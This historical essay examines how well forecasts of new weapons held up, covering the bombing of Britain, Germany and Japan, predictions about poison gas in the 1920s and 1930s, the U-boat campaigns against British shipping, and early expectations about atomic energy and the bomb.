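People left London faster when they expected bombing than during the bombing itself. About 1.44 million people, 17% of the population, left Greater London between mid-1939 and the end of September, before any serious bombing. Only 914,000, or 12%, left between mid-1940 and mid-1941, a period that included the whole Blitz. Titmuss acknowledged that some of the most frightened people may have left in 1939 and stayed away, so that those who faced the Blitz were a hardier group. But he thought few had stayed away, because most of those who left had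 soon returned.

Later historians have questioned how much the medical figures show. Croft (2016) found that wartime doctors disagreed about the extent of civilian neurosis, and that official policy helped create the story that it was rare. Deciding which reactions were normal was partly a political judgement. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Durodie, Jones and colleagues agree with Titmuss that admissions for mental illness rose little, if at all. But they point out that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital, and that some distress may have appeared as physical complaints such as indigestion. Titmuss mentioned research linking bombing to perforated stomach ulcers.

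Historians still disagree about how widespread fear and breakdowns were, according to The Psychologist. But the theory of the knock-out blow depended on panic, not just fear, on a scale that would stop the country from functioning. *Public Panic and Morale* concludes that panic was rare and arose only in particular circumstances.

This does not refute Douhet, because he had imagined far heavier attacks. In *Public Panic and Morale*, Durodie, Jones and colleagues attribute some of Britain's resilience to the weakness of the German bombing, which was never concentrated enough to make most civilians expect to die. Germany was a harder test, because by the end of the war the Allies had dropped more than 25 times as many tons of bombs on it as it had dropped on Britain.

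### Bombing Germany

For the first two years of the war, the RAF mostly missed its targets. It had switched to night bombing because it lost too many aircraft to German defences in daylight, and its crews had trouble finding their way in the dark. In the summer of 1941 D. M. Butt, an official in the War Cabinet Secretariat, compared crews' claims from 100 night raids with photographs taken as they released their bombs. Among crews who said they had reached their target in Germany, only one in four had come within five miles of it. About a third of the force had not reached the target area, according to an account in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993).

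A circle with a five-mile radius covers about a thousand times the area that Douhet expected ten bombers to destroy. Churchill told the head of the RAF that there seemed little use in continuing to bomb at night without an improvement. The RAF developed radio navigation aids, and in February 1942 it adopted a policy of bombing whole towns, the smallest targets its crews could find.

Even then, German war production roughly tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a study of the bombing's effects, estimated that raids on towns reduced Germany's total production by 2.5% in 1942, 9% in 1943 and 17% in 1944. A British survey compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had hardly been bombed. Between April 1943 and June 1944, output in the heavily bombed towns fell 13.7% short of output in the others, but the shortfall in war production was only 6%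 because the Germans had protected their armaments industry by shifting losses onto civilians.

Bombing did eventually wreck the German economy, mainly by cutting its transport. Harrison and Voth describe how railway shipments collapsed from August 1944 in the 23 districts that the Allies attacked but did not fall in the districts they spared. Armaments production followed a month or two later. Noble Frankland, one of the official historians of the British campaign, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that bombing contributed very little to victory before July 1944 and a great deal afterwards. Bombing also forced Germany to put fighters, guns and more than a million workers into air defence and repairs. These serious effects took years and did not depend on panic.

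The American survey found that bombing made Germans, including Nazi party members, more willing to surrender and less trusting of their leaders. But morale was no worse in towns hit by 30,000 tons of bombs than in towns hit by 6,000, and "depressed and discouraged workers were not necessarily unproductive workers". Douhet had expected resistance to collapse once the attack became heavy enough.

More recent research by Adena and colleagues, which Harrison and Voth summarise, suggests that the survey missed some active opposition. Adena and colleagues used treason trials to track resistance in 911 cities. The chance that an episode of resistance would begin in a given city was 2.1% in a month without bombing and 19.7% in a month when the city was bombed. Fighter aces also shot down fewer aircraft after raids on their home towns. The police may have prosecuted people more readily after a raid,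 which would exaggerate the rise in resistance. Still, the research is good evidence that bombing turned some Germans against the war. Most Germans never joined any organised resistance, and under a dictatorship an unhappy population had few ways to make its government surrender.

### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

A few raids did cause destruction on the scale Douhet had imagined. In a firestorm, many fires merge, and the rising hot air draws in winds strong enough to spread the flames and uproot trees. People in cellars can die from heat or carbon monoxide even if no bomb hits the building, so following the usual advice to take shelter can be fatal.

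The RAF started a firestorm in Hamburg on the night of 27 July 1943. The raids of that week killed about 37,000 people, and around 900,000 fled. This was the closest Germany came to the predicted collapse. Angry citizens confronted Nazi officials, some party members hid their badges, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, feared that a few more such attacks would finish Germany. But Hamburg's factories recovered much of their output within months, and the RAF could not produce firestorms at will. It bombed Berlin heavily that winter without causing one.

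The bombing of Dresden in February 1945 killed up to 25,000 people. Germany fought on for twelve weeks, until Allied armies had overrun most of the country. Dresden is weak evidence on whether such an attack could have ended the war earlier, since by then Hitler was refusing to surrender despite certain defeat on the ground.

The deadliest raid hit Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945, when 279 American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries on crowded districts of wooden houses. The fires burned about sixteen square miles and killed at least 80,000 people. That is nearly fifty deaths per ton, almost three times the rate that British planners had assumed before the war. Japan kept fighting for another five months, while the Americans went on to burn large parts of more than sixty Japanese cities.

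These raids let us separate the theory's physical claims from its psychological ones. Morale in Britain might have held only because the bombing was light. The bombing of Tokyo was worse than the planners had feared, and Japan's government still did not surrender within days or weeks.

### Japan's surrender

Bernard Brodie, an American nuclear strategist, wrote in 1952 that the Second World War had proved Douhet wrong on almost every important specific point. But he thought Douhet's gravest error, overestimating the damage a ton of bombs could do, no longer mattered. Dudney explains that one aircraft with an atomic bomb could by then do more damage than a whole fleet had before. On this view, Douhet's estimate of bomb damage became realistic about 25 years after he made it.

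That is a fair defence of what he wrote about destruction. Whether it also applies to his claim about surrender depends largely on Japan, which gave up within days of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. But the effect of atomic bombing is hard to separate from the other pressures on Japan. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria the next day, when the Americans also bombed Nagasaki. Japan was already short of food and fuel because American submarines and mines had cut off most of its shipping.

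The Strategic Bombing Survey gave most of the credit to conventional air power. It concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or the threat of invasion. Nobody can test that claim. The historian Richard Frank considers the atomic bombs essential to the surrender, while Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack mattered more, because it ended Japan's hope that Moscow would help it negotiate a peace. The political scientist Robert Pape argues that civilian suffering hardly influenced Japan's leaders. In his view, they surrendered because the blockade and the Soviet advance had ruined their plan to defend the home islands.

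The emperor's statements support more than one account of the surrender. In his broadcast to the nation on 15 August, he mentioned the enemy's "new and most cruel bomb". In his message to the armed forces two days later, he mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb.

Even if the atomic bombs were decisive, they did not produce the popular uprising that Douhet expected to force a surrender. The six men on Japan's Supreme War Council split evenly over the terms of surrender, and the emperor decided. Some of these leaders did fear an uprising, which is the best evidence for Douhet. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, privately called the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack gifts from heaven, because they let Japan stop fighting without admitting that conditions at home were the reason.

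## Poison gas

Douhet wanted bombers to drop poison gas along with explosives and incendiaries, and many people between the wars feared the gas most. They had plenty of evidence about what gas could do. Armies had used about 113,000 tons of it in the First World War, whereas only about 300 tons of bombs had fallen on Britain.

### The record of 1915–18

Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 91,000 deaths, according to Robinson (1971), a history of chemical weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. These estimates are rough, because Russians made up about 60% of the dead and only Britain and the United States kept reasonably good records. *Gas Warfare*, from 1914-1918-online, gives 496,000 casualties for France, Germany, Britain and the United States together, about a quarter fewer than Robinson gives for the same countries.

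In the British army in France, gas caused 7.6% of battle casualties but only about 0.9% of battle deaths. These figures exclude men who died before reaching a medical unit, and allowing for them raises the estimated share of deaths to a little over 1%. *The Chemistry of World War I Gas* (Patton, 2026) also puts the share for the whole war below 1%.

The chance that a gassed British soldier would die changed greatly as the weapons changed:

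| Period | Main German weapon | Casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 1915 | Clouds of chlorine | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| December 1915–August 1916 | Clouds of chlorine and phosgene | 4,207 | 1,013 | 24% |
| July 1916–July 1917 | Shells with lung gases | 8,806 | 532 | 6% |
| July 1917–November 1918 | Shells with mustard gas | 124,702 | 2,308 | 1.9% |

The first row is an estimate by the general who commanded Britain's gas troops. The figures for shells are too low because they leave out some men who died at the front.

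The first troops attacked with chlorine had no masks, and some of the early masks were useless. J. B. S. Haldane, a biochemist serving as an infantry officer, tested masks on himself in a small room filled with chlorine. In *Callinicus*, a published lecture on chemical warfare, Haldane (1925) recalled that badly designed home-made masks kept arriving in France and now and then led to "a battalion or so being wiped out".

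Better masks and training saved many lives, but they explain only part of the fall in the death rate. A mask that works usually prevents a casualty altogether. The men gassed in 1916 were probably those whose masks failed or who put them on too late, and almost a quarter of them died. Mustard gas had the lowest death rate, because it blisters the skin and so put masked men in hospital without killing them. Shells filled with lung gases still killed about 10% of their casualties in the last sixteen months of the war. The Germans gave up cloud attacks on the British after August 1916, which is the clearest sign that masks worked. Haldane explained that these attacks had become less effective as masks improved.

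### Forty tons for London

In May 1928 phosgene leaked from a chemical firm's premises in Hamburg. Two months later the House of Lords debated what gas could do to London (Hansard, 1928). Lord Danesfort said that a sudden air attack could destroy "the lives of millions" within a few hours. The Earl of Halsbury, who had worked on plans for bombing Germany in the First World War, said that just under 2,000 tons of phosgene would make the air lethal over a triangle of London stretching from Chalk Farm to Clapham and the docks. He added that phosgene was out of date and that forty tons of a newer arsenic-based smoke would be enough. He said that a single large bomb filled with this smoke and dropped in Piccadilly Circus would kill everyone between Regent's Park and the Thames.

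Halsbury divided 2,000 tons by fifty to get forty. He based this on a War Office medical manual, which gave the concentration of smoke that an ordinary person could just tolerate for five minutes. Smoke of that strength causes pain and misery but rarely kills. He had calculated the amount needed to make London unbearable but presented it as enough to kill everyone there.

Robinson traces the forty-ton figure to a different source, a lecture earlier in 1928 by an expert who compared a gas attack with the amount of soot in a London fog. People who repeated the figure left out the lecturer's many qualifications. In both accounts, a dose that would irritate people came to be described as one that would kill them.

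If four million people lived in the area Halsbury had in mind, he was predicting 100,000 deaths per ton of gas. Gas used in the First World War killed an average of 0.8 people per ton. Londoners in 1928 didn't have the masks that soldiers had, but that could hardly explain a difference of more than 100,000 times.

Halsbury repeated the forecast for years. In December 1928 he told a peace meeting that 42 tons of mustard gas could in theory wipe out London, according to the Otago Daily Times' *A Fearful Possibility* (1928). He had switched to a different chemical, but the tonnage was almost the same. By January 1933 he was saying that it would take two or three days to destroy London's population, as reported in Papers Past's *Future Warfare*.

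More cautious bodies also expected disaster. Delegates to a Red Cross conference in Rome in 1929 assumed that an enemy would break open shelters with explosives, drive people into the streets with incendiaries and then kill them with gas. They estimated that protecting a typical European city would cost about $160 a head, decided this was too much, and concluded that only a stronger ban on gas could save civilians.

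### Haldane's argument

In *Callinicus*, published three years before Halsbury's speech, Haldane defended chemical warfare and wanted Britain to withdraw from an international agreement against it. His main argument was that gas was more humane than shells. Mustard gas killed fewer than 4,000 of its 150,000 British casualties, or about one in forty, while shells killed one in three of the people they hit.

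This comparison makes gas look thirteen times less deadly, but it exaggerates the difference because it ignores how many people each weapon hits. Robinson reprints estimates that a ton of mustard gas caused about 36 casualties and a ton of high explosive about five. Applying Haldane's death rates gives 0.9 deaths per ton of mustard gas and 1.7 per ton of explosive, so gas was still less deadly, but only by a factor of about two. The estimates come from an officer of the American Chemical Warfare Service, who may have been inclined to see gas as an effective weapon.

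Haldane also estimated what gas would do to a city. Over a few nights in March 1918, the Germans had fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into about twenty square miles near Cambrai, an area the size of central London. The shells caused 4,500 casualties and fifty deaths, all among men who had taken off their masks too soon. Haldane guessed the same attack on central London would cause ten times as many casualties if the people there had masks. At the Cambrai death rate, about 500 people would die. He thought the same number of high-explosive shells would kill tens of thousands.

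This was a much better method than Halsbury's, because it started from an actual attack and adjusted for the differences. The adjustment was still a guess and depended on masks that Londoners did not yet have. Haldane thought gas would probably do less harm than explosives even without masks, but he did not rule out "a disaster of the very first magnitude". He wanted the government to consider giving masks to people in large towns and teaching schoolchildren to use them.

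He also found that one of the alarming forecasts had a misplaced decimal point, which made a length ten times too long. Because the calculation was for a volume, the result was a thousand times too high, and ten aeroplanes seemed able to do the work of ten thousand.

### Gas in the open air

Forecasts like Halsbury's multiply the concentration of gas that would harm a person by the volume of air over a city. This assumes that the gas spreads evenly and stays in place. In the open, wind and turbulence thin it out and carry it away, and almost none of it enters anyone's lungs. People can also leave the area or go indoors, and Haldane thought that a closed upstairs room without a fire would be nearly gas-proof.

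Halsbury knew that wind and rain had helped clear the gas in Hamburg, but he considered this extremely lucky, although both are common in northern Europe. Colonel Gibson, an American chemical officer, estimated that wiping out Kansas City would take 80 tons of phosgene, dropped with extreme accuracy by at least forty unopposed bombers. Even then, he told Time in 1938, a slight breeze would blow the gas away.

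J. A. Chamier of the Air League, which promoted aviation, estimated some of these losses in *Air Bombing*, a 1933 letter in The Spectator. He assumed that at most a tenth of the bombs' weight would end up as gas, and that only a tenth of the gas would be concentrated enough to be dangerous. If each aircraft carried half a ton of bombs, getting forty effective tons over London might take 8,000 aircraft. Chamier was guessing too, and the League had an interest in playing down the danger because it opposed restrictions on civil flying. He corrected the estimate of how much gas would reach people, but he still accepted Halsbury's claim that forty tons would be enough if spread properly, which rested on a mistake about the lethal dose.

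### Masks for the whole country

The British government prepared for gas attacks on a large scale. In January 1937, newsreels announced that a factory in Blackburn would make half a million masks a week, according to *Keep Calm and Carry One*. *The Age of the Gas Mask* describes how people across the country queued for fittings in September 1938, when war over Czechoslovakia seemed close, on what became known as Gas Mask Sunday. The government handed out 38 million masks during the crisis. By the end of May 1939, it had issued more than 46 million to local authorities, according to Hansard (1939).

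Thousands of people got masks of the wrong size in 1938, and there were not enough suitable masks for everyone. Time also reported that a senior civil servant in charge of air raid precautions had hinted that the Home Office exaggerated the risk of gas. Yet the masks were a sensible precaution even for someone who believed Haldane's figures rather than Halsbury's, because they made the worst case much less likely and threatened nobody. Neglecting research on high explosive was a more serious mistake, because explosives and fire were what later killed people.

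### Why armies did not use gas

After the First World War few people doubted that armies would use gas again. By 1945 the countries at war had accumulated at least half a million tons of chemical weapons but had used very little of them. Neither side made significant use of gas on the battlefields of Europe. Japan used it against China, and Germany murdered huge numbers of Jews and other prisoners with it in sealed chambers at its extermination camps.

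Fear of retaliation is the best-known explanation for why neither side used gas. Each side worried that a few gas shells at the front might lead to gas bombs on its capital, and each overestimated what the other could do. Robinson thinks this fear was strong but made little difference, because hardly any commanders wanted to use gas anyway. Many senior officers disliked it and did not think it very useful. They trained their troops in it grudgingly, and mostly for defence. Each side prepared for gas because it believed the enemy favoured it.

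Despite this dislike, a country facing defeat might well have used whatever weapons it had. In May 1940, with a German invasion possible, Churchill told his cabinet that "we should not hesitate to contaminate our beaches with gas", according to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*.

Robinson judges that most countries' stocks of gas were probably too small to do significant damage until the last two years of the war. *Poison Gas in War*, a New Republic article from the middle of the war, argued that Germany might have found gas useful only in England, and that it had lacked control of the air there since August 1940.

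American planning against Japan is a useful test, because by 1945 Japan had little chance of striking back at American cities. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved an increase in gas production for possible use in the invasion of Japan planned for November, but they never asked President Truman for permission to use gas. They still feared gas attacks on the landing force and on civilians in China, and Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first. They also had other effective weapons. Incendiaries had just burned much of Tokyo, and making more gas bombs would have left fewer casings for them. In July the Americans tested the atomic bomb.

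Protection against gas probably mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the threat of retaliation. Robinson points out that the large-scale gas attacks between 1918 and 1945 were always against opponents known to lack either masks or the means to retaliate. When Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, for example, the Ethiopians had neither masks nor gas, so their case cannot show which would have protected them. Britain had both, and the most likely explanation for Germany not using gas against it is that Germany had too little to gain to risk retaliation, and Britain's millions of masks reduced the likely gain further.

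In 1938 a chemist, Professor Kendall, came close to predicting what happened. He argued that a country would use gas only if it was desperate and its enemy could not retaliate.

### How to score the forecasts

The prediction that the next European war would be a gas war was wrong. But Germany never used gas against London, so the absence of gas deaths in the Blitz does not prove that Haldane was right about what it would do to the city. The warnings may have prevented gas attacks by prompting Britain to issue masks, but nobody knows whether Germany would have used gas against a country without them.

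Halsbury's forecast instead fails because he mistook an irritating dose for a lethal one, an error anyone could have found in 1928. If a forecast's condition never comes true, the only way to judge the forecast is to check its reasoning.

### The nerve agents

The sceptics were wrong about what chemists would invent. A 1929 essay, reprinted as MIT Technology Review's *Chemical Reaction* (2013), rightly dismissed the idea that a gas could annihilate whole populations. But it also reported the opinion of James Norris, who had led American research on offensive gas warfare, that nobody was likely to discover deadlier gases. Haldane expected future chemical weapons to be "not so very unlike those of the past". In late 1938 Time reported that most scientists denied that any new mystery gas existed.

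In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles, including the muscles used for breathing. They kill in much smaller doses than earlier poison gases. Sarin followed in 1938. Germany later made about 12,000 tons of tabun and loaded much of it into shells and bombs.

Allied intelligence largely missed Germany's development of nerve agents. In 1943 a captured German chemist described the new agent, tabun, to British interrogators, but British experts doubted the report and did not act on it. The Allies did not understand what Germany had until they captured some of the shells in April 1945. German leaders, however, overestimated what the Allies had. Otto Ambros, an executive of the company that made tabun, later testified that he had told Hitler in 1943 that the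 Allies probably had nerve agents too. This mistake may have helped keep Germany from using nerve agents against the Allies, who were not expecting them.

In a December 1928 speech, reported in Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*, Halsbury correctly predicted the invention of an entirely new gas, but his forecast of its effects was absurd. Haldane was much closer on the effects of gas, though he failed to foresee the invention.

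### Aum Shinrikyo

Fifty years after the war, a Japanese religious group, Aum Shinrikyo, used sarin, one of the German agents, on the Tokyo subway. The group had thousands of followers, trained chemists and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming, and the group wanted to overthrow the Japanese government. It tried and failed to kill people with biological weapons, and it built a factory intended to make sarin by the ton.

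The factory never worked as planned. In June 1994 the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, five members released it on five trains during the morning rush hour, hoping to disrupt an expected police raid. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020. More than 5,000 people sought medical treatment, most of them with mild symptoms or none. The following month, a truck bomb built by two men killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

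Aum's attack should have been easier than gassing a city from the air, because the trains were enclosed and nobody on them had a mask. It killed fourteen people, and more competent attackers might have killed many more, since the group had made the sarin in a hurry and released it crudely. But Aum had spent years and a fortune on chemical weapons and still had not learned to make good sarin in quantity or to spread it effectively.

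## The submarine and the atomic bomb

The submarine was already in service before the First World War, unlike the deadlier gas that scientists had wrongly doubted anyone would find. Price (1996), in *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine*, counts 29 in the German navy in 1914, and Britain and France had more. Naval officers argued about what submarines would do to battleships, but few expected them to sink the merchant ships that brought Britain its food.

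### Fisher's warning

Admiral John Fisher had led the Royal Navy from 1904 to 1910. In May 1913, Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, asked him whether submarines might make Britain's position as a trading island untenable (Terraine, 1990, *The U-Boat Wars, 1916-1945*). Fisher later published his memorandum on the subject in *Records* (1919).

Fisher ruled out the alternatives to sinking a merchant ship one by one. The law of the time required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine had no spare men to sail a captured ship home and could not escort it into harbour. Damaging the merchant ship's engines would achieve little. A warning shot would reveal the submarine to a ship that might be carrying guns. He concluded that there was "nothing else the submarine can do except sink her capture". He called this barbarous and could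 suggest no answer except reprisals.

Any captain who used a submarine against trade would face the same choice, so the argument did not depend on how ruthless the Germans were. But Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, and Prince Louis of Battenberg, its professional head, replied that no civilised power would do such a thing. According to Terraine, most of the Admiralty agreed with them, and the Germans had no such plan.

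Few other people had the chance to disagree with the memorandum. A minister told Parliament in 1918 that it had gone to the prime minister and Churchill, but not to the Admiralty Board or the Committee of Imperial Defence (Hansard, 1918). However, on Christmas Day 1913 Churchill wrote to three of the Board's members about a submarine paper by Fisher (Churchill Archives Centre catalogue, 1913), so some of the Board probably knew the argument.

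### "Danger!"

In July 1914 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, described the same threat in a short story, "Danger!". Eight submarines from the small country of Norland sink food ships around Britain, and after about five weeks the starving British make peace. The Strand Magazine printed the story with comments from naval experts. The Weekly Dispatch reprinted those comments in *Stolen Blockade Plan* (1915), after the real blockade had begun.

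Some of the experts doubted that anyone would try it. Admiral Penrose-Fitzgerald did not think any civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships, and Admiral Henderson thought officers who sank neutral vessels could be shot. Others doubted that submarines were good enough. Admiral Domvile said they could not stay at sea for so long without more fuel, and compared the story to Jules Verne. But Admiral Kennedy thought a few daring crews might do a lot of damage, and Frank Bullen, a writer of sea stories, called the plot "eminently probable".

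The technical objections held up better than the moral ones. Henderson had also said that the attackers would need many more submarines, and Germany failed to starve Britain in 1917 with more than a hundred. Conan Doyle's forecast was milder than his story. In 1913 he had written that submarines would raise food prices but would not cut off most of Britain's supplies. He wanted a Channel tunnel and more home-grown food, and a story about higher prices would have been a weaker argument for them. When Germany announced its first submarine blockade in February 1915, he called it "murderous and unscrupulous but futile", because he thought submarines needed another five years of development.

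Herwig reports in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that a German naval officer passed the story to the fleet commander and the Kaiser soon after the war began. The story may have encouraged the attackers rather than helping to prevent the attacks it predicted.

Submarine enthusiasts made errors too. Admiral Percy Scott argued in 1914 that submarines had made surface warships useless, according to The Dominion's *Battleship v. Submarine* (1914). *Naval Warfare*, a newspaper cable from London, reported Lord Sydenham's reply that this was a "fantastic dream". Fisher wrote that surface ships could no longer maintain a blockade. Yet British surface ships blockaded Germany throughout the war, from a safer distance than in the past. Germany's health office blamed the blockade for 730,000 deaths.

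### From warning shots to torpedoes

Churchill's confidence in civilised powers proved misplaced within three months of the war's start. On 20 October 1914 a German submarine, or U-boat, sank a British merchant ship for the first time. Six days later another torpedoed a French passenger steamer without warning and killed about forty people. According to Terraine, U-boats gave no warning in 21% of their sinkings in 1915, 29% in 1916 and 64% by May 1917. The captains had the incentives that Fisher described. The British strengthened those incentives with Q-ships, decoys that looked like harmless merchant ships until a U-boat surfaced beside them and they uncovered their guns.

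For two years, it was mainly fear of the United States that held the German government back. Gay (2026), in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, describes a series of crises in which Americans died, Washington protested and Germany promised more restraint. That restraint lasted only until Germany's leaders decided they could win before the Americans arrived.

### Holtzendorff's five months

In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the German Admiralty Staff, told them that they could. Holtzendorff (1916), in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, set out the calculation for Field Marshal Hindenburg. He first added up the ships supplying Britain, then subtracted what five months of sinking without warning would remove:

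| | Million tons of shipping |
|---|---|
| British ships | 6.75 |
| Ships of Britain's allies | 0.9 |
| Neutral ships | just over 3 |
| **Total supplying Britain** | **10.75** |
| Sunk, at 600,000 tons a month | 3.0 |
| Neutral ships frightened away (two-fifths) | 1.2 |
| **Total lost** | **4.2, or 39%** |

Holtzendorff's letter predicted that British traffic would fall by 39%. An English translation has it falling "to" 39%, but the arithmetic gives a fall of 39%, and he later refers to the three-fifths that would remain. He thought Britain could not bear such a loss and would ask for peace within five months. He expected a campaign that began by 1 February 1917 to be over by 1 August, before the next harvest.

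His forecast of the sinkings was very accurate. Losses to U-boats and other causes had been between 308,000 and 341,000 tons a month from October 1916 to January 1917, according to WWI Today, so he was predicting that losses would nearly double. Herwig calculates that the U-boats sank an average of 630,000 tons a month in the first four months of the campaign and 506,000 in the next two. April 1917 was the worst month for shipping losses in either world war, with 881,027 tons lost. That month Admiral John Jellicoe, who then led the Royal Navy, told an American colleague that the Germans would win unless the losses stopped, and that he saw no way to stop them.

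Britain was still fighting on 1 August. Holtzendorff had accurately forecast what the submarines could do, but a British surrender also depended on several later steps, and he was wrong about most of them.

He assumed that losing ships meant losing food. Herwig points out that four ships a day could carry all the grain Britain needed. With three-fifths of its shipping traffic left, Britain could still bring in the grain by giving it priority and doing without other cargoes.

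He also thought the British could not ration food, because they had too few officials and too little discipline. But the government appointed a food controller, whose department was buying and selling 85% of the nation's food by the end of the war. Mixing other cereals into bread saved about thirteen weeks' supply of wheat flour, roughly as much wheat as Holtzendorff thought Britain had in reserve. Farmers ploughed up about a million acres of grassland in 1917 and a similar amount the next year.

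The stock of ships was not fixed either, because Britain could requisition neutral vessels and draw on the rest of the world's shipping. Changes in what Britain produced and consumed eventually freed 6.7 million tons, more than the 4.2 million that Holtzendorff expected to remove. He also counted on panic among the British and the neutrals, which he called "an indispensable precondition for success", much as Douhet later counted on panic under bombing. No general panic followed, and Germany soon had to let several neutral neighbours go on trading with Britain.

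Convoys disproved another assumption, that U-boats would keep finding targets. Holtzendorff thought U-boat captains would welcome the sight of a convoy, and the Royal Navy resisted using convoys. But a submarine can spot thirty ships sailing together from only slightly further away than it can spot one, so grouping the ships left most of the sea empty. A U-boat that did find a convoy had to attack with its escorts nearby. Of some 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy, 393 were lost, or about one in 240.

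Britain survived Holtzendorff's five-month deadline mainly because it had more slack than he had allowed for. Convoys became general only in the summer of 1917, and compulsory rationing came later still, so both came too late to explain this, though they do explain why a longer campaign also failed.

Herwig thinks the campaign was limited largely by the number of U-boats. A German officer had estimated in 1914 that a blockade of Britain would need at least 222. Germany had 111 when the campaign began, and only about 32 were on patrol in the waters around Britain and in the Atlantic at any time. A larger force might have succeeded. But the U-boats sank as much shipping as Holtzendorff had said would be enough, so the shortage doesn't explain why his forecast was wrong.

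The deadline mattered because the Germans used it to dismiss the danger from America. Holtzendorff accepted that the United States might declare war, but he argued that American troops could not arrive in considerable numbers in time. He was right about 1917, but by the summer of 1918 American troops were landing at a rate of 10,000 a day. Almost half of the men the US Navy escorted sailed in German liners that had been seized in American ports. Holtzendorff had expected the crews to disable these ships.

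According to The Spectator (1917), Karl Helfferich, the treasury secretary, had warned in February 1916 that the navy's forecast of victory in six months was unproved and that the campaign would probably bring America into the war. Herwig finds that even the campaign's opponents mostly argued in the navy's terms, about tons of shipping and weeks of wheat. It would have been more useful to ask what would happen to Germany if the estimate was wrong by a year.

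### Moonshine

Fisher could watch submarines practising outside Portsmouth harbour, but physicists judging the prospects for atomic energy in 1933 had no such machine to observe. That September Ernest Rutherford, whose Cambridge laboratory had split atoms with an accelerator the year before, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine".

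He had a good reason. His colleagues had fired protons at lithium, and each proton that split a nucleus released far more energy than it had carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so almost all the protons missed. The experiment used much more energy than it produced, and a bigger machine of the same kind would have too.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed by a report of the speech in The Times. Soon afterwards, while crossing a street, he thought of a way around the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the two would become four, then eight, and so on. Eighty doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take less than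 a millionth of a second.

Rutherford was right about the one method he knew, but he also ruled out all the others. He may have been less certain in private. Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, recalled Rutherford telling him a few years earlier that this research might one day matter for the country's defence.

Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain one. He assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret, after the War Office had seen no reason for secrecy. He then spent years testing the wrong elements, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to give up on the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons split uranium. Until then, anyone judging Szilard's forecast by its results would have called it a failure.

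Early in 1939 Szilard urged other physicists to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction in uranium. Enrico Fermi called the possibility remote. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said about ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later explained that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the odds, because Fermi was giving a best guess and Szilard was deciding what to plan for.

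Szilard's attempt at secrecy did not go well, since a French team published its results that spring. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of what AI researchers have drawn from nuclear history, cites a study by Katja Grace that found he had limited or ambiguous success.

Many experts still thought a bomb impractical. Niels Bohr said in 1939 that making one would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. In March 1940, however, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, might sustain an explosion. The real figure for a bare sphere is about fifty kilograms, so their estimate was about eighty times too low. But an aircraft could also carry fifty kilograms, and the mistake helped persuade the British government to take the bomb seriously.

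Even in 1945, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief military adviser, told Truman that the bomb would never go off, and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Expertise in ordinary explosives was not much help, because the bomb's energy came from nuclear fission rather than a chemical reaction.

### Trinity and Hiroshima

Before Trinity, the first atomic test, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, bet on how powerful the explosion would be. Norman Ramsey bet on zero. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, chose the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, George Kistiakowsky 1,400, Hans Bethe 8,000 and Edward Teller 45,000. Isidor Rabi arrived late, took 18,000 because no other number was left, and won. The usual figure for the yield is 21,000 tons, though a recent reanalysis puts it nearer 25,000.

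Four of the five who chose earlier guessed too low, three of them by a factor of fifteen or more. A betting pool is a poor survey of expert opinion, since players pick numbers that nobody else has taken and sometimes bet as a joke. But official expectations had been low too. In December 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected the first bomb of this design to yield about 500 tons. The designers knew how much energy each splitting atom would release, but they were much less sure how many atoms would split before the bomb blew itself apart.

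In May 1945 Oppenheimer estimated that an atomic bomb dropped on a Japanese city would kill about 20,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 on the first day or soon after, and perhaps 140,000 by the end of the year, three and a half to seven times his estimate. The yield does not explain the error, because the bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, which was within the range Oppenheimer had given.

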